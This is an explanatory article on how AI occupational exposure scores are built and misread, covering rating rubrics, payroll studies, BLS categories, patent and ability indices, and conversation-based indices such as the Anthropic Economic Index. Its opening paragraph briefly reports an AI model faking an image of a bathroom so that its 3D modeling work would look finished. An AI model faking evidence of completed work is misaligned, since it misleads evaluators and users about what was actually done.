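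The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the 3D model to spot the fake. AI agents are still weak at using 3D modeling software, so an AI judge can miss the same things as the AI it is judging. Rating exposure is a different task, but if an AI judge can be wrong by a factor of two or three when it has the finished work, there is little reason to trust the *level* of a rating based on one sentence.

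### Young workers in exposed occupations

An exposure score that misstates the share of tasks automated could still be useful if it predicts which jobs will change. The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which uses monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. The November 2025 version covers millions of workers up to September 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided occupations into five groups by exposure and tracked employment by age within each group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to the least exposed, after the researchers adjusted for changes affecting each firm as a whole. Older workers in the same occupations saw no comparable fall.

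The 16% relative decline compares young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations with their employment in the least exposed, so it doesn't mean that 16% of their jobs disappeared. Their employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 6% between late 2022 and September 2025, while older workers' employment in those occupations grew by 6 to 9%. A relative decline of 16% could occur even if employment in the most exposed occupations stayed flat, as long as it grew by 19% in the least exposed.

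The pattern fits with AI replacing some entry-level work. It held when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms and jobs that people can do remotely. Entry-level employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate work, and grew in those where they mostly use it to augment work, with a person staying involved.

Other changes after 2022 may also have affected the occupations most exposed to AI. The Financial Times describes a paper that found remote work explains the fall in entry-level hiring better than AI does. Its measure of remote work came from job advertisements, while earlier studies used judgments about which jobs people could do from home. The two explanations are hard to separate because exposed jobs tend to be desk jobs. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, the correlation between AI exposure and suitability for remote work is 0.54.

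The timing is also disputed. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) uses the 2023 scores to study unemployment risk and finds that exposed jobs began to deteriorate before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposure did not meaningfully predict young workers' employment in earlier years, including during the pandemic. The two results may be compatible, since unemployment risk and the number of people on a payroll are different measures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that factors other than AI may explain part of what they found. Most studies that link exposure to employment have this problem, according to Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*.

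### What a ranking can establish

People usually defend exposure scores by saying they are meant to rank occupations, so their levels matter less. This defence works well for *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which sorts occupations into fifths by exposure. Dividing every score by three would leave each occupation in the same fifth, so the paper's 16% estimate would not change.

This depends on the ranking being right, and the evidence on that is mixed. Northwestern University quotes Yin saying that the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other", but the studies with other rubrics found close agreement. The ranking is probably reliable for broad contrasts, such as office work against construction, but much less so for the order of two office jobs.

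If employment fell most in the highest-scoring occupations, that would be evidence that the scores reflect something connected with the fall, but it wouldn't show how much of the work AI was doing. Employers might cut junior hiring by 16% because AI had taken over 16% of the work, because it had taken over half while demand had grown, or because they expected it to take over a lot more next year.

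A comparison between occupations also misses effects that are the same in all of them. If AI reduced employment by 10% in every occupation, the most exposed fifth would do no worse than the least exposed, and the study would find no effect. The same would be true if AI increased employment equally everywhere. A ranking of occupations also barely changes when AI gets better at everything at once, even if the amount of work it can do doubles.

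### The Bureau of Labor Statistics' categories

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) took the ranking approach when it published exposure categories in August 2026. It combined five existing sources. Three estimate what AI could do by comparing its capabilities with the tasks or abilities each occupation involves, and two are based on records of how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, according to TechInformed.

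The BLS converted the sources' scores to percentile ranks, took the median rank for each occupation, and used clustering (grouping similar values) to sort occupations into four categories: low, moderate, high and very high. Percentile ranks remove disagreements about the level of exposure. Two sources that put the occupations in the same order will produce identical ranks, even if one scores them all high and the other scores them all low. The median limits the influence of any one unusual source. If an occupation's five ranks were 20, 55, 60, 65 and 95, the median would be 60, and it would stay at 60 if the 95 fell to 70.

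The exposure categories can't be converted back into an amount of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) that a category is relative to other occupations and does not imply a high or low level of exposure in absolute terms. It adds that the categories do not estimate worker replacement or the probability that employers will adopt AI, forecast productivity, or separate automation from augmentation.

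The agency also acknowledges that its three theoretical sources assume AI capabilities from no later than mid-2023. Most of the five sources leave out image and video generation. The ranks may still be roughly right if AI has improved evenly since then, but an occupation that depends heavily on images could now belong in a higher category.

The BLS published the categories alongside its employment projections for 2025 to 2035, which show that a job's category is a poor guide to its future. Customer service representatives and web developers are both among the 206 occupations with very high exposure, but the agency expects employment to fall by 5%, or 141,800 jobs, for customer service representatives and to grow by nearly 4% for web developers.

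## Exposure inferred from patents and from human abilities

The ratings discussed so far are answers to a direct question about a task, usually whether AI could halve the time it takes. Two older kinds of exposure score don't use that question. One compares the wording of patents with the wording of tasks. The other is based on which human abilities AI is related to and how much each occupation relies on them. The best-known examples of both date from before ChatGPT, and researchers still use them. They are even less like a share of tasks automated than the ratings are, because their final scores only place occupations relative to one another.

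### Webb's patent measure

The patent method comes from *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (Webb, 2019), a working paper last revised in January 2020. Patents describe what inventions are for, so if many AI patents are about diagnosing diseases, occupations that involve diagnosing diseases are exposed to AI.

Webb first finds AI patents by searching for machine-learning terms such as "neural network". The search found 16,400 patents, according to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*. A language-processing program then extracts pairs of verbs and their objects from the patent titles. For example, "Neural network system for diagnosing heart disease" gives the pair (diagnose, disease). The titles gave about 8,000 pairs in all.

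The same program extracts pairs from O\*NET's task statements. Patents and task statements often use different nouns for similar things, so Webb groups nouns into broader concepts using WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. A patent about diagnosing a disease can then match a task about diagnosing a condition.

Each pair's score is its share of all the pairs in AI patents. An occupation's score is the average over the pairs in its tasks, with more weight on tasks that O\*NET rates as frequent, important and relevant. The last step converts the occupations' scores into percentile ranks.

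### One task worked by hand

Suppose the AI patents contain exactly 8,000 pairs, and a doctor has the task "interpret tests to diagnose patients' conditions". The task contains two pairs. If (diagnose, condition) appears 40 times in the patents and (interpret, test) appears eight times, then:

(diagnose, condition) = 40/8,000 = 0.005

(interpret, test) = 8/8,000 = 0.001

Task total = 0.006

Suppose the doctor's only other task is to advise patients, and the pair (advise, patient) appears in no AI patent. If the first task has a weight of 0.6 and the second a weight of 0.4, the doctor's score is:

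(0.6 × 0.006 + 0.4 × 0) / (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.0036/1.6 = 0.00225

The denominator counts the pairs in each task, so a long task statement doesn't get a higher score just for having more verbs.

The result means that an average pair from the doctor's tasks makes up about 0.2% of the pairs in AI patents. This is a share of patent wording, not a share of the doctor's work. The calculation doesn't include how well the inventions work or how long a diagnosis takes. If the score is higher than those of 80% of occupations, the doctor is at the 80th percentile, which is much easier to misread as a share of work than 0.00225 is.

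The score also does not depend on the total number of AI patents. If inventors filed twice as many AI patents of every kind, the 40 would become 80 and the 8,000 would become 16,000, but the doctor's score would stay at 0.00225.

### What patents record and what they leave out

A patent records what an inventor wanted to protect. Patents are therefore useful evidence of where inventors are putting their effort, and they don't depend on a rater's opinion of AI. Brookings goes further and presents the method as showing, in "precise, objective terms", what AI can do or may soon be able to do. The matching is objective in that anyone who runs the same program on the same text will get the same pairs. But inferring a capability from a patent requires an extra assumption, because an inventor can patent a method that never becomes a product. The pairs would be the same whether the 40 patents on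 diagnosis described 40 systems that hospitals tried and rejected or one excellent system and 39 variations on it. They would also be the same whether a diagnosis cost one dollar or a thousand.

Patents can also make AI look less capable than it is. Companies keep some of their methods secret and publish others without patenting them. The problem is particularly bad for general-purpose models, because a patent on a better way to train a neural network gives the pair (train, network), which matches hardly any task statements. A chatbot built with that method might draft contracts and answer customers' questions, but the patent's title wouldn't mention either.

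RAND (2023) also matched patents to work, and found that nearly all US occupations had some exposure to AI patents by 2020. Counting every occupation with any exposure would therefore give a figure close to 100%, although AI was doing far less of the work than that. RAND also found that, for technology patents in general, exposure was highest for tasks that workers do less often. If the same is true of AI patents, a count of exposed tasks would overstate the exposed share of working time.

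The best evidence for the patent method comes from software and industrial robots. Webb first applied the method to these technologies and found that employment and wages fell in the most exposed occupations, so the overlap in wording does seem to provide some information about which jobs a technology affects. Exposure percentiles don't show how many jobs will be lost, so Webb used the relationships estimated from software and robots to predict the effects of AI. Those predictions depend on the assumption that AI will affect exposed occupations as the earlier technologies did.

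### The AI Occupational Exposure index

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, start from abilities instead of tasks. Their index, the AI Occupational Exposure index or AIOE, uses ten applications of AI:

- abstract strategy games
- real-time video games
- image recognition
- answering questions about images
- image generation
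- reading comprehension
- language modelling
- translation
- speech recognition
- recognising musical instruments in recordings

O\*NET describes every occupation in terms of 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension, finger dexterity and static strength. Felten and colleagues surveyed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, about how the ten applications relate to these abilities. They used the answers to give each of the 520 pairs of application and ability a score between 0 and 1. An ability's exposure is the sum of its ten scores, so an ability that scored 0.5 with every application would have an exposure of 5.

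An occupation's exposure is a weighted average of its abilities' exposures:

AIOE = Σⱼ (Aⱼ × Lⱼ × Iⱼ) / Σⱼ (Lⱼ × Iⱼ)

Here Aⱼ is the exposure of ability j, Lⱼ is its prevalence in the occupation (the level the job requires), and Iⱼ is its importance. Dividing prevalence and importance by the maximum on their O\*NET scales makes them count equally. For chief executives, oral comprehension scores 4.5 out of 5 for importance and 4.88 out of 7 for prevalence, which gives a weight of about 0.63. Static strength has a prevalence of zero, so its weight is zero.

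Finally, Felten and colleagues standardise the scores by subtracting the average across occupations and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. An occupation with average exposure then has a score of 0, and a score of 1 means one standard deviation above average.

### A small example with three abilities

A version with three applications and three abilities is enough to show how the index works. The relatedness scores here are invented.

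| Ability | Image recognition | Language modelling | Speech recognition | Ability's exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written comprehension | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Near vision | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Static strength | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The next table applies these to three occupations. Each weight is prevalence multiplied by importance.

| | Editor | Surgeon | Roofer |
|---|---|---|---|
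| Weight on written comprehension | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Weight on near vision | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Weight on static strength | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Weighted sum of exposures | 1.28 | 1.62 | 0.58 |
| Sum of weights | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Exposure before standardising | 1.28 | 1.08 | 0.58 |
| Standardised exposure | 1.02 | 0.34 | −1.36 |

The surgeon has the highest weighted sum because surgery needs a lot of every ability. Dividing by the sum of the weights corrects for this and gives the editor the highest score. In the real index, surgeons were 3.28 standard deviations above average before this correction and physicists were 3.14 above. After it, physicists were still well above average at 1.35, but surgeons were slightly below at −0.05.

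The roofer's score is negative because Felten and colleagues standardised the scores to make occupations easier to compare. They explain that they don't mean to suggest exposure can be negative, so the score doesn't mean that AI creates extra work for roofers.

### Relatedness leaves out what AI does

A relatedness score is the same whether AI replaces an ability or assists it. Speech recognition, for example, is clearly related to understanding spoken language. A hospital could use it to replace typists, or a clerk with poor hearing could use it to follow meetings and keep working. Felten and colleagues describe themselves as "agnostic" about whether AI will augment or replace people, and say that the index does not measure how automatable an occupation is.

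The index also doesn't measure how good AI is at anything. An earlier version, from 2018, took account of how much each application had improved between 2010 and 2015. The 2021 version dropped this to look forward, so it gives all ten applications equal weight. Language modelling, the basis of today's chatbots, has the same weight as recognising musical instruments. The large improvement in language models since 2021 has not changed the published scores.

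Felten and colleagues checked the index against job advertisements and found that employers were more likely to ask for AI skills in exposed occupations. This suggests that the index identifies jobs where AI is relevant, but it is weak evidence of automation, since an employer who advertises for AI skills is still hiring a person.

Researchers can easily lose this distinction when they use an index someone else built. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs*, explain that workers are more exposed when AI can perform more of the tasks in their occupation. They then rank occupations with the AIOE, which contains no information about tasks or whether AI can perform them. Their ranking may still be reasonable, but their explanation fits an index based on how many of an occupation's tasks AI can perform.

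### Why a percentile or standardised score can't be a share

An occupation at the 80th percentile scores higher than 80% of occupations, whether AI could do 3% of its work or 90%. Standardised scores preserve a little more information, because they show whether the gap between two occupations is large or small compared with other gaps. They still lose the overall level. Here are two imaginary worlds in which an index has measured the true automation share of each occupation perfectly, and a researcher has then standardised the results:

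| | Editor | Surgeon | Roofer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI does in world A | 8% | 6% | 1% | 5% |
| Work AI does in world B | 90% | 80% | 55% | 75% |
| Standardised score in both worlds | 1.02 | 0.34 | −1.36 | 0 |

AI does 15 times as much work in world B as in world A, but the standardised scores and percentiles are the same in both. So even a perfect measure of automation would stop being an automation share once someone standardised or ranked it. To recover the shares from standardised scores, a researcher would need the original average and standard deviation. For the AIOE, even restoring those would only give a sum of relatedness scores.

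Large gaps in percentile can come from small differences between jobs. When Felten and colleagues weight abilities by importance and level, cognitive abilities make up 80% of those required of both accountants and mathematical technicians. Yet accountants are at the 99th percentile of the AIOE and mathematical technicians are at the 68th. The difference comes from the other 20%, which for accountants is mostly sensory abilities such as vision and hearing. Crowd workers saw those as more closely related to AI than physical abilities. This doesn't show that the share of work AI can do is 31 percentage points higher for accountants than for mathematical technicians.

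A single score for each occupation also doesn't show how exposure is spread across its tasks. In a model by Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), employers need fewer people in an occupation when its average exposure rises. But if the technology affects only a narrow set of tasks, workers can spend more time on the others, and demand for these workers may fall less or even rise. Automatic telephone switching took over most of what operators did, while a tool that files economists' expenses takes over very little of their work and frees them for the rest. The AIOE isn't calculated from individual tasks, so it can't be used to distinguish these cases.

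### Frey and Osborne's 47%

People were treating automation scores as shares of jobs lost well before language models. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated the probability that computers could automate each of 702 US occupations. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to extend the labels to all 702, based on how much each occupation required qualities such as originality, persuasion and manual dexterity. About 47% of US workers were in occupations with a probability above 0.7. News reports often presented this as a forecast that 47% of jobs would disappear.

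A probability of 0.9 in this study is the model's estimate of how likely an occupation is to belong with the ones the researchers had labelled automatable, not the share of its work that computers could do. If the probabilities were accurate, about nine in ten occupations with that score would be automatable. The 47% counts everyone in the high-probability occupations, even occupations that scored only 0.71. Frey and Osborne were also estimating what would become technically possible over an unspecified period, perhaps a decade or two, and did not try to predict how many jobs employers would actually automate.

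The model assigned most occupations a fairly low or fairly high probability. In the data that Eloundou and colleagues compiled to compare their ratings with earlier measures, a quarter of occupations had a probability of 0.07 or less and another quarter had 0.88 or more. This makes the 47% less sensitive to the exact cut-off than some of the worker counts based on β, but no closer to an automation share.

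### Five measures on five scales

Eloundou and colleagues' comparison also shows how little the numbers have in common. It includes the unstandardised 2018 version of the ability index and an index of "suitability for machine learning", which Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock built by having people rate work activities against a rubric. The last column here rescales each measure so that its lowest score is 0 and its highest is 100.

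| Measure | Lowest | Average | Highest | Average when rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI patent overlap (percentile) | 1 | 54.5 | 100 | 54 |
| Ability index, 2018 version | 1.42 | 3.56 | 6.54 | 42 |
| Suitability for machine learning | 2.60 | 2.99 | 3.55 | 41 |
| Frey and Osborne's probability | 0 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 51 |
| GPT-4's β rating | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 33 |

The patent figure in the last column is close to 50 because percentiles always average about 50 when all occupations count equally. The ability figure depends on the highest score any occupation received. If that score had been 5 instead of 6.54, the average would have been about 60 with no other change. The five figures in the column are therefore not all estimates of how much work AI can do, though they could easily be mistaken for that.

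*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) standardises the AIOE and GPT-4's β ratings to compare how each relates to working conditions, but cautions that this does not make them equivalent in technological scope. The AIOE draws on ten applications of AI, including strategy games and music recognition, while β covers language models and the software that developers could build on them. A result "per standard deviation of exposure" therefore means something different for each measure.

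### How far the indices agree

If patents, abilities and ratings all measured the same thing, they should at least put occupations in a similar order. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, compared exposure measures from several studies and found that they converge on high-wage jobs as the most exposed. Below that broad pattern the agreement is patchy. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, calculated the correlations across 773 occupations:

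| Pair of measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| AIOE and GPT-4 ratings | 0.86 |
| AIOE and patent overlap | 0.03 |
| GPT-4 ratings and patent overlap | −0.03 |

The patent measure is almost uncorrelated with the other two. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) reports a higher correlation of 0.31 between the patent measure and the ability index (AIOE). The sources don't explain the difference, which might come from different versions of the scores or different ways of matching occupations. Even with a correlation of 0.31, one measure accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the other.

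Rai's simple correlation of 0.86 is more surprising, given that Eloundou and colleagues wrote that the ability index was for the most part not correlated with their ratings. Both findings can be right, because they were describing a regression, which estimates how each measure relates to their ratings while holding the others constant. The regression also included scores for routine manual work, robots and software. If the ability index mainly separates desk jobs from physical ones, the other measures had already accounted for most of what it could add. Eloundou and colleagues also used the 2018 version of the index.

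In the same regression, the patent measure had a small but statistically significant relationship with GPT-4's ratings. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of patent overlap was associated with an increase of about 0.06 in β, which ranges from 0 to 1. Together, all the earlier measures and average pay accounted for 69% of the variation in GPT-4's main ratings.

Because the indices disagree, researchers can run their analysis with several of them. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, a study of job advertisements by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues, uses the ability index, the patent measure and suitability for machine learning because each rests on different assumptions about what AI can do. A result that appears with all three is more convincing than one that depends on a single index. In *AI Exposure Predicts Unemployment Risk*, Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025) found that individual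 exposure measures were poor predictors of which US occupations had high unemployment risk, while a combination of them did much better, perhaps because each index captures a different part of how technology affects jobs. This finding also makes it harder to defend any single index as the definitive measure of exposure.

Mouchel and colleagues argue that researchers need to show an exposure score is valid instead of assuming it, because nobody can observe exposure directly. One way is to check whether two indices agree, but agreement only helps if the indices don't share a flaw.

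### Do the scores measure AI or desk work?

Rai argues that the AIOE and GPT-4's ratings share a flaw. Both correlate strongly with an index of how much cognitive ability an occupation needs (0.85 for the AIOE and 0.70 for the ratings), and even more strongly, but negatively, with manual ability (−0.91 and −0.83). A measure of manual ability that contains no information about AI could therefore predict about 83% of the variation in the AIOE.

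Rai finds that a single factor accounts for about 88% of the variation in the data on the ten AI applications behind the index. Crowd workers apparently connected strategy games, translation and image recognition with much the same abilities, even though the technologies sound very different. Felten and colleagues noticed the same pattern and found it reassuring, because it meant their results didn't depend much on which applications they had chosen. It also means that the index contains close to one piece of information about each job instead of ten.

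Any good measure of AI exposure should give higher scores to people who write reports than to people who lay bricks, because AI is better at writing reports. A strong correlation with cognitive work therefore doesn't prove that a measure is wrong. The correlation becomes a problem when a study tries to attribute a change in pay or employment to AI, because anything else that affected desk jobs, such as remote work, could look like an effect of AI. In Rai's example, wages in exposed occupations diverged from wages in others before ChatGPT's release. After adjusting for cognitive content, this divergence almost vanishes and the link between exposure and higher wages reverses.

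The patent measure doesn't have this problem, since its correlation with cognitive content is only 0.13. But a measure that was mostly noise could also have a low correlation, and Rai cautions that the patent measure's validity is untested. Webb's results for robots and software are some evidence that the measure isn't mostly noise, though they don't directly test the AI scores.

Rai's argument also matters for interpreting the agreement between newer indices. Schaal had a language model score about 19,000 tasks on features that might affect how easy they are to automate in the long run, such as how much training data exists and how much of the skill is hard to put into words. The scores correlated at 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, though the instructions were completely different. Schaal takes this as confirmation that the rating method is robust, but it could equally mean that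 a language model will separate office work from physical work when asked almost any sensible question about AI.

Schaal also writes that older indices are "hardly related" to those made since language models arrived. That fits the patent measure well but is hard to reconcile with Rai's correlation of 0.86 between the 2021 AIOE and GPT-4's ratings.

### Whether exposed workers use AI

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct check on what the scores can predict, by comparing six of them with a survey of American workers. The survey asked workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026 whether they used generative AI for their jobs. Three of the scores were Eloundou and colleagues' α, β and ζ, and the others were the patent measure, the AIOE and suitability for machine learning. Depending on the score, exposure explained between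 5% and 53% of the differences in use across occupations.

Bick and colleagues suggest that an exposed occupation might use little AI because the work involves confidential data, the workers lack the skills to use AI well, or the score is wrong about how much AI helps. Clerical and administrative jobs tended to have high exposure but relatively low use. For example, 7.6% of receptionists and information clerks reported using generative AI at work, compared with about 80% of chief executives.

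The survey tests whether the scores predict adoption, which is different from automation. A chief executive who asks a chatbot to shorten a speech counts as a user, and a receptionist whose employer replaced her with an automated phone system isn't in the survey as a receptionist.

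## Exposure counted from AI conversations

Surveys of AI use depend on people remembering and reporting what they did. Companies that run chatbots can examine the conversations themselves, and several now sort them by the kind of work each one resembles. This gives shares of conversations, from which one can infer little about shares of work without knowing how much work each conversation replaced. The results look closer to an automation share than scores based on ratings, patents or abilities do, because they describe what people do with AI rather than what a rater thinks it could do. The limit on inferring shares of work also applies to the data that the best-known series, the Anthropic Economic Index, labels "automation".

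### From a conversation to a task

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index. The researchers started with a million conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 on the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product. They analyzed these with Clio, a tool that uses Claude to read conversations and shows researchers only grouped results, to protect users' privacy.

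Claude assigned each conversation to the O\*NET task it most resembled. Nearly 20,000 tasks are too many to choose from at once, so the researchers arranged them in a tree. Claude picked a broad group, then narrower groups inside it, until it reached a single task. A request to fix a bug in a website would probably be assigned to modifying software to correct errors, the most common task in later samples. The researchers then kept only tasks with at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts, and added up the conversations by occupation. Computer and mathematical occupations had the largest share, 37.2%.

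The task assigned to a conversation describes its topic and doesn't show what job the user has. A question about nutrition might come from a dietitian or from someone planning their own meals, and Handa and colleagues note that someone who asks for a basic omelette recipe isn't necessarily a cook. Later editions of the index therefore also record the purpose of each conversation. In November 2025, 46% of Claude.ai conversations were for work, 19% were for coursework and 35% were personal, according to Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*.

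### The automation and augmentation labels

Claude also sorts the conversations into five types of interaction, which the index combines into two groups.

| Interaction | Group | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | The person hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Claude does the task while the person reports back, for example with error messages |
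| Task iteration | Augmentation | The person and Claude refine a piece of work together |
| Learning | Augmentation | The person asks for information or an explanation |
| Validation | Augmentation | The person asks Claude to check their work |

Handa and colleagues reported 43% automation and 57% augmentation. Appel and colleagues give slightly lower figures for the same period, apparently because they leave room for conversations that fit none of the five types. On that basis, the shares for Claude.ai moved as follows:

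| Sample | Automation | Directive conversations alone | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 27% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 39% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 32% | 52% |

Between August and November 2025, the share of Claude conversations in which people handed over whole tasks fell by four points. This reversed much of an earlier increase, which had suggested that people were quickly learning to delegate to AI. Appel and colleagues suggest that new features, such as file creation and memory, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. They had also switched to a newer Claude model to label the conversations. They say such switches tend to have modest effects, but the fall was small enough that the switch could explain it.

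Businesses and developers mostly reach Claude through its programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests. About three-quarters of API records counted as automation in November 2025, including 64% that were directive. Part of the gap between the API and the chat product comes from the unit of measurement. An API record is one request and one response, with no link to earlier or later requests. A record from the middle of a long exchange could therefore look like a task that someone handed over with no further input.

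In the next sample, from February 2026, augmentation rose slightly on Claude.ai and in the API, while automation fell sharply in the API. Anthropic (2026) describes these changes in its main report without giving the new percentages. Because automation in the API fell much more than augmentation rose, many records may have moved out of both groups. By then a large part of the API traffic came from Claude Code, a programming agent that splits a job into many small requests, and the index labels each request as a separate task.

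Anthropic's June 2026 edition replaced the week-long samples with continuous sampling and combined ordinary chats with sessions in Cowork, a product for longer tasks. Its main text gives no new overall split, so the November 2025 figures, 45% for chat and about 75% for the API, are the latest that the main reports state. People now use these products quite differently.

### Three percentages that are easy to confuse

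The index produces three kinds of percentage, and news stories and papers can easily swap one for another.

| Percentage | Example | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about a task | Correcting software errors: 6% | All sampled conversations |
| Tasks that appear in the logs | Physical therapists: 25% | The tasks O\*NET lists for one occupation |
| Conversations labelled automation | Claude.ai: 45% | All sampled conversations |

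The 6% share for correcting software errors could fall even if Claude corrected more errors than before, as long as other uses grew faster. A similar shift happened between November 2025 and February 2026, when the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of Claude.ai conversations. Some coding had moved to the API, and personal use had grown.

The 25% for physical therapists means that a quarter of their listed tasks, including research and patient education but not hands-on treatment, appeared in the logs often enough to count. The threshold is 15 conversations in a million, so a task with 0.0015% of the conversations counts as much as one with 6%. The conversations don't have to involve a physical therapist.

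The index then applies a second threshold, to the share of an occupation's tasks that appear in the logs. In the original data, about 36% of occupations had at least a quarter of their tasks there, and about 4% had at least three-quarters. By November 2025, the share with at least a quarter had risen to 49%. This newer figure combines all the samples so far, so a task that appeared once stays in the count even if people stop using Claude for it. The figure would be the same if Claude had saved each of those occupations only an hour a year, so "49% of jobs" doesn't mean half the work in the labour market.

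Handa and colleagues conclude that AI adoption is lower than predicted, but they compare two figures that measure different things. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of US workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected, while Handa and colleagues found that about 57% of occupations showed use in at least 10% of tasks. The first figure is a share of workers and counts a task if AI could halve the time it takes, whereas the second is a share of occupations and counts a task if enough conversations resemble it. Handa and colleagues also credit Eloundou and colleagues with concluding that language models could one day automate around half of all tasks, although the halved-time rule doesn't measure automation.

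### How 45% of conversations can be 2% of the work

Suppose an economy has 1,000 workers who each work 40 hours a week, for a total of 40,000 hours. People in this economy have 10,000 conversations with AI each week.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 |
| Conversations labelled automation | 4,500 |
| Those that are for paid work | 2,000 |
| Those with a result someone uses | 1,600 |
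| Work that each of these replaces | 30 minutes |
| Total work AI does | 800 hours |

If the other 5,500 conversations help people without taking over any of their work, AI does 800 of the 40,000 hours, so the automation share weighted by hours is 2%. The index would show 45% automation.

The index and AI's share of the work can also change independently. If people had 5,000 fewer augmentation conversations and nothing else changed, the index would rise from 45% to 90% automation (4,500 out of 5,000), but AI would still do 2% of the work. If people instead had five times as many conversations of every kind, the index would stay at 45% while AI's share of the work rose to 10%.

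To get from the published label to a share of hours, a researcher would therefore need the total number of conversations, how many of the automated ones were for work, how often someone used the result, and how much human work each result replaced. The index has estimates related to some of these, but it doesn't show the total number of conversations, because each sample contained a million regardless of how many took place that week. In November 2025, Claude estimated that the average Claude.ai task would take a person 3.1 hours alone. This isn't a measure of how much job time each conversation replaced, because the average includes homework and personal projects, and some of the work would never have been done without AI.

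### What "automation" leaves to a person

The automation label describes how someone delegated a task within a conversation. A manager who asks Claude to translate a press release and accepts the first version has had a directive conversation. She may also have spent the morning deciding what to announce, and may spend the afternoon checking the translation with a colleague and sending it out, but the index includes only the conversation. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that the true share of augmentation may be higher because people can edit Claude's answers outside the conversation.

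In a feedback loop, the person does some of the work during the conversation. For example, a programmer tests Claude's code by running it, pastes in the error message when it fails, and tries again.

Feedback loops are also hard to distinguish from task iteration. Anthropic's June 2026 edition illustrates a feedback loop with someone who asks for edits to an email and then wants it more casual. Handa and colleagues illustrate task iteration with someone who asks for a marketing strategy and then wants more concrete metrics. Feedback loops count as automation and task iteration counts as augmentation, but the person seems to contribute about as much in both examples.

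Product design also affects whether a task is counted as augmentation or automation. In the June 2026 data, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had one human prompt. A company that moved its blog writing from chat to Claude Code could turn augmentation into automation without changing how many posts its staff publish. The time staff spend on each post might fall a lot or hardly at all, depending on how carefully they check the result.

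Conversations labeled augmentation can also replace human work. If someone asks Claude to explain a lease instead of paying a lawyer, the conversation counts as learning, which is a type of augmentation. If a publisher has Claude check a translation that a second translator used to check, the conversation counts as validation, which is also augmentation. So the share of conversations that replace human work could be higher than the 45%.

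A rising share of conversations labeled as automation does not necessarily mean that people are getting better at using AI. In February 2026, people who had used Claude for at least six months were more likely than newer users to iterate on their work and less likely to give directive instructions. They also brought harder tasks, and their conversations succeeded more often. If more users come to use AI this way, it could take on more work while the share of conversations labeled as automation falls.

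### Coverage weighted by time and success

The count of tasks in the logs treats a task that fills most of the week like one that comes up twice a year, and it ignores whether Claude did the task well. Appel and colleagues address both problems with a measure called effective AI coverage, published in January 2026. For each occupation:

effective AI coverage = sum over tasks of (share of working time × Claude's success rate)

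Tasks that don't appear in the logs add nothing to the exposure score. The share of working time comes from estimates of how long each task takes and O\*NET's ratings of how often workers do it.

Suppose a clerk has nine tasks, and two of them appear in the logs. Simple coverage is 2/9, or 22%. If those two tasks take up 70% of the clerk's week and Claude succeeds at them 80% of the time, effective coverage is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. In another job, nine of ten tasks might appear in the logs but take up only 40% of the week, with a success rate of 60%. Simple coverage would be 90% and effective coverage would be 24%.

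In the real results, accounting for time and success moves some occupations up and others down. Data entry workers have one of the highest scores even though only two of their nine tasks appear in the logs, because those two include their main task, reading and entering data from source documents, and Claude usually succeeds at it. Radiologists also move up, because interpreting images and writing reports take up so much of their time. Microbiologists move down. Half of their tasks appear in the logs, but their most time-consuming work is hands-on research with laboratory equipment. In general, occupations with nearly all their tasks in the logs score lower once time and success are included.

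Effective coverage has the same form as the automation share, A = Σ wᵢ aᵢ, with working time as the weight and the success rate in place of aᵢ. This is much better than counting tasks, but a success rate is still the wrong quantity for aᵢ, because it measures how often Claude succeeds on requests that resemble the task. People tend to bring requests they expect to work, as Appel and colleagues point out, so success rates could be lower on the rest of the task. For example, a question about one scan may be much easier than a radiologist's day of scans, patient histories and urgent calls.

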